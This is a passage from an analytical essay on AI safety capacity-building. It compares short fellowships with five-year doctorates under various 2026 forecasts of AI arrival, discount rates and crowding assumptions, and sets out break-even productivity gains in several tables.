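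Trammell's objection about multiple funders may be weaker for training than for research as a whole. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, by a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, reports that the organisation's capacity-building team gave away over $150 million in 2025. The team has funded MATS, 80,000 Hours, university groups and BlueDot Impact's introductory courses. A funder that large can't treat the rest of the field as fixed, so it has more reason to hedge than any of the programmes it pays for. But universities and governments pay for most doctorates, and they mostly don't base the number they fund on AI timelines.

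In the comments on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, a reader asked whether short timelines should shift people towards direct work. The reply was that people, including some university students, often go from first getting involved to doing useful work in less than a year, so most programmes still look very good, with high-school programmes the main exception. If the fast route in the invented example took a year instead of six months, the slow route's share of the budget under a logarithm would rise only from 13% to 17%.

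### Spend before AI arrives, or during?

Funders are still arguing about when to spend. In the 2026 Forethought podcast episode *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, Will MacAskill and Tom Davidson argue for spending most philanthropic money once AI is rapidly accelerating progress. They think investments could plausibly grow 10- to 100-fold, and that the arrival of AGI is not a deadline for spending.

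*Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence*, a reply from August 2026, reports that MacAskill's draft suggested a large donor might give away 5% of its budget before the end of 2029. The reply recommends 30–50%, partly because a donor who waits may provide a smaller share of total funding. Many future donors already hold their wealth in AI companies, so their money will grow as fast as anyone's. A donor who gives $1 billion now might provide half of that year's funding, but after everyone's investments have grown tenfold, the same donor's $10 billion might be only 1%.

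If research simply adds up, what matters is the total by the time AI arrives, so comparing shares of one year's funding exaggerates the difference. The reply's other main argument is stronger for training. New organisations need years to work out what to do and earn trust, and much more funding later can't make up for that lost time. Forethought itself makes a similar point in its note on leverage, where it argues that building a strong AI safety community in China would be more valuable if AI comes late, partly because it will take a long time. Slow training also depends on an early start. In the invented example, starting it two years later reduces its output from 40 units to 32 if AI takes 15 years, and from four to zero if AI takes six.

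### Models of training portfolios

Nobody seems to have published a model that divides a training budget between fast and slow routes across a range of AI arrival dates. *Labor, Capital, and the Optimal Growth of Social Movements* (Sempere, 2020), an unfinished draft, comes close. It covers how a movement should allocate its people and money, including the choice between direct work and recruiting others. But its graphs span 100, 1,000 and 10,000 years, so the difference between a fellowship and a doctorate is hard to see.

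The nearest recent model is in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), which considers how an AI developer should divide computing power between safety research, research that makes AI more capable, and customers. Capability research speeds itself up because each stronger model does research faster, so a delay in one month changes how much can happen in the next. In the main scenario, capability research is complete after 18 months, when a doctoral student who started at the same time might still be taking classes.

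## The models run on the forecasts of 2026

All of these models need a forecast of when AI will arrive, and most published models used forecasts that are now out of date. The medians of 2026 forecasts differ by about a decade, partly because the forecasters are predicting different events.

### What each forecaster is predicting

Ord has the latest median, 2038. He forecasts the arrival of AI that could take over the world if misaligned and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. In March 2026 he gave it a 10% chance of arriving within three years and a 10% chance of taking more than a century.

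Greenblatt's main forecast is for when AI research and development will be fully automated. Levin, in the newsletter Multiplier, put Greenblatt's view at about a 25% chance by September 2028 and 50% by March 2031. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Greenblatt had raised the estimate for the end of 2028 from about 15% to a little under 30%. Others expect it sooner. Todd told 80,000 Hours in May that Jack Clark of Anthropic put the chance of automated AI research by the end of 2028 at 60%.

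Full automation of AI research is a different milestone from AI that can do every job. On the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ryan Greenblatt* episode, Greenblatt gave a median of about 2033 for AI that beats people at any job it is given. A doctoral student who starts in January 2027 and takes five years would therefore probably graduate after AI research is fully automated but before AI beats people at every job.

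Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, forecasts an easier milestone, "minimal AGI", which The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* describes as AI that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically do. He expects full AGI, which could also produce exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories, three to six years later. In November 2026, according to Digg, he put the chance of minimal AGI before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%. If it arrives in 2027, full AGI would follow between 2030 and 2033, around the time the doctoral student graduates. On his numbers, the chance that minimal AGI has not arrived by January 2032 is at most 35%, but for full AGI it is roughly two-thirds.

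Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* that Hassabis, Legg's colleague, now expects AGI within two to three years. The forecast has no probability attached, so a survival probability can't be calculated from it.

### The AI Futures Project's revisions

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Daniel Kokotajlo, has changed its forecasts most. At the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast was 2030 for the arrival of TED-AI, the project's term for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the project's medians earlier by about a year and a half, mainly because AI was improving at coding faster than the forecasters had expected. By August, as a reader of the project's blog noted, Kokotajlo's median was November 2028.

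The largest revision came in November, after METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past and that AI probably caused around 80% of the speed-up. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

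The forecasters then kept only the simulated futures that matched the new estimate. In those, the median date for a "superhuman AI researcher" was February 2027. This milestone is reached when a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the best human researchers without AI. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. All the forecasters now think the milestone will probably arrive in 2027, and they put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35–65%. They published quickly and warned of possible modelling errors, though they doubted any would change the main conclusions.

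These forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development, but a student needs a forecast that includes that possibility. For example, a 30% chance of a slowdown large enough to rule out arrival in 2027 would lower a 50% forecast for that year to 35%.

The early dates are worth taking seriously. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that most had underestimated it, including Todd's own. AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and things they expected within six months tended to take six to 18. If longer forecasts slipped by the same proportion, which is far from certain, Hassabis's two to three years would become two to nine.

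### One trainee under each forecast

Someone who starts training in January 2027 would be ready in July 2027 after a six-month fellowship, or in January 2032 after a five-year doctorate. The table compares each route with starting research at full output immediately. It assumes that the person does no useful research during training, works at a steady rate afterwards and retires in January 2067.

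| Forecast and event | Not arrived by July 2027 | Not arrived by January 2032 | Break-even gain, fellowship | Break-even gain, doctorate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, March 2026: transformative AI | 98% | 76% | 3% | 29% |
| Greenblatt, 2026: full automation of AI research | 92% | 44% | 9% | 126% |
| Kokotajlo, early 2026 (since revised): TED-AI | 92% | 44% | 6% | 70% |
| Halstead, August 2026 (since revised): Automated Coder | 86% | 34% | 7% | 61% |
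| AI Futures Project, November 2026: TED-AI | 59–81% | 18–34% | 10–16% | 131–147% |
| Legg, November 2026: minimal AGI | 59% | 18% | 16% | 147% |

The figures are illustrations and depend on some interpolation. The models assume a constant annual chance between the dates a forecaster gives, and keep the latest value after the last date. All the remaining probability falls after January 2027. Legg and the November update give no probabilities beyond 2027, so those rows use Greenblatt's annual chance of about 15% from 2028.

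Brendan Halstead's row uses a different event, the Automated Coder, because its probabilities are unusually detailed. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines this as AI so useful for coding that a company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using it. In the same update, Halstead gave it a 60% chance of arriving by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. Human safety research could still be useful after that, so the row probably understates how much of a career would count.

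The required gain is at most 16% for the fellowship under any of these forecasts, and ranges from 29% to 147% for the doctorate. Under Ord's forecast, the doctoral graduate would have to be 26% more productive than someone who takes the fellowship. Under Greenblatt's, the graduate would have to be 108% more productive.

Greenblatt's forecast and Kokotajlo's older one both give a 44% chance that AI has not arrived when the student graduates, but the required gain is 126% under Greenblatt's and 70% under Kokotajlo's. Kokotajlo put 24% of the probability after 2036, so the graduate might have decades to work. Greenblatt's published dates stop at 2031, and the table assumes that the 15% annual chance continues after that. If Greenblatt's later probabilities resemble Kokotajlo's, the required gain would also be about 70%. It is therefore useful for a student to ask a forecaster how likely it is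 that AI won't have arrived by graduation, and when it would probably arrive in that case.

The November forecast raises the required gain only a little above Greenblatt's, even though it cuts the chance that AI has not arrived by January 2032 to 18–34%. If AI arrives in 2027, someone who skips the doctorate gets only a few months of research done, so little research is lost by doing the doctorate. Most of a career's expected output comes from futures in which AI arrives later.

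That result depends on the annual chance falling to 15% after 2027. If the chance were 50% in both 2027 and 2028 and 15% after that, the required gain from the doctorate would be 178%. If it stayed at 50% every year, the required gain would be 3,100%. The forecasters think AI is already speeding up its own development, so a high chance in 2028 seems plausible even if 2027 passes without TED-AI. The calculation also gives a month of research the same value in every future, although research in the last months before AI arrives could matter far more than usual.

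### Converting discount rates into forecasts

A forecast can be compared with a discount rate by converting the share of value that remains into an annual rate. If a share S remains after n years, the equivalent annual rate is 1 − S^(1/n). Ord's 76% after five years is equivalent to about 5% a year, Greenblatt's 44% to about 15%, and Halstead's 34% to about 20%.

The next table applies the earlier models to a five-year delay. The last column shows how soon AI would have a 50% chance of arriving if arrival were the only reason for the discount.

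| Model | Equivalent annual rate | Value left after five years | Break-even gain | Even odds of arrival within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Todd, 2022 | 5% | 77% | 29% | 13.5 years |
| Levin, 2026, before leverage | 8% | 66% | 51% | 8.4 years |
| Lawsen, 2023 | 12% | 51% | 94% | 5.2 years |
| Levin, 2026, with leverage | 17% | 38% | 161% | 3.6 years |
| Center for AI Safety, 2023 | 20% | 33% | 205% | 3.1 years |

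Todd's 2022 rate fits Ord's 2026 forecast almost exactly. The Center's rate is much higher, but it mostly reflects the growth of the field. As a forecast, it would have implied even odds by about August 2026, three years after the Center published the model.

The two Levin rows differ only because of leverage, since both use the same estimates of when important decisions will be made. Todd and Lawsen differ mostly in their forecasts, and Todd's later argument about a growing community would be an additional factor.

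If someone adopts the Center's 20% as a total rate, the amount left for crowding and everything else depends on their own forecast of arrival. Under Greenblatt's forecast, arrival accounts for about 15% a year, which leaves about 6% (1 − 0.80 ÷ 0.85). Ord's forecast leaves about 15%. With a 50% chance of arrival in 2027 and 15% a year after that, arrival alone averages 24% a year over the five years, so a total rate of 20% would be too low.

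If the 20% instead covers only crowding, Greenblatt's 44% multiplied by the Center's 33% leaves 14% of the value, and the doctorate would have to make the student about seven times as productive. This reading is closer to the Center's reasoning, but someone who chose 20% because they expect AI soon would be counting AI's arrival twice.

### Counting crowding twice

Crowding is even easier to count twice, because it appears under several names. Levin's threefold weight for work before 2029, relative to 2029–2036, already includes some crowding. The midpoints of those periods are five years apart, and a 20% annual discount over five years has about the same effect as that weight. Someone who applied both would value the later work about a ninth as much as the earlier work.

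The illustrative table shows these effects for the same doctoral student. The first row includes only the chance that AI arrives. The second adds crowding of 10% a year, and the third instead applies Levin's leverage weights to the year the student does the research. The last row includes both crowding and the leverage weights.

| Break-even gain for the doctorate | Ord's forecast | Greenblatt's forecast |
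|---|---|---|
| Arrival only | 29% | 126% |
| Arrival and 10% crowding | 118% | 282% |
| Arrival and Levin's leverage weights | 114% | 357% |
| Arrival, crowding and leverage weights | 348% | 728% |

Moving from Ord's forecast to Greenblatt's raises the required gain by 97 percentage points, and adding 10% crowding to Ord's forecast raises it by 89. Two people could therefore both conclude that a doctorate has to roughly double a student's output but need different evidence to change their minds, because one expects AI soon and the other expects the field to fill up.

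The last row isn't entirely wrong, because Levin's weights also reflect how much easier it is to plan for an early arrival. Someone who wants to include both effects, or who uses Cotton-Barratt's logarithm, should first remove neglect from the leverage weight.

### The assumed gain from training

The remaining disagreement is about how much training raises output. Levin assumed that a two-year master's degree adds 40%. A five-year doctorate that added the same amount would be worthwhile under only one forecast in the first table, Ord's. In the invented budget, slow trainees were four times as productive as fast ones, and a doctorate with that 300% gain would be worthwhile under every forecast in the table. The worked example of sprinting or investing used a 25-fold difference in impact under medium timelines, which would outweigh even the double-counted figures.

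If the student works at half of full output throughout the doctorate, the first table's break-even gains for a doctorate all halve. The break-even gain falls from 126% to 63% under Greenblatt's forecast, and from 29% to 15% under Ord's. A doctorate that adds 40% would then also exceed the break-even gain under Kokotajlo's older forecast and Halstead's, but still not under Greenblatt's or either of the November forecasts.
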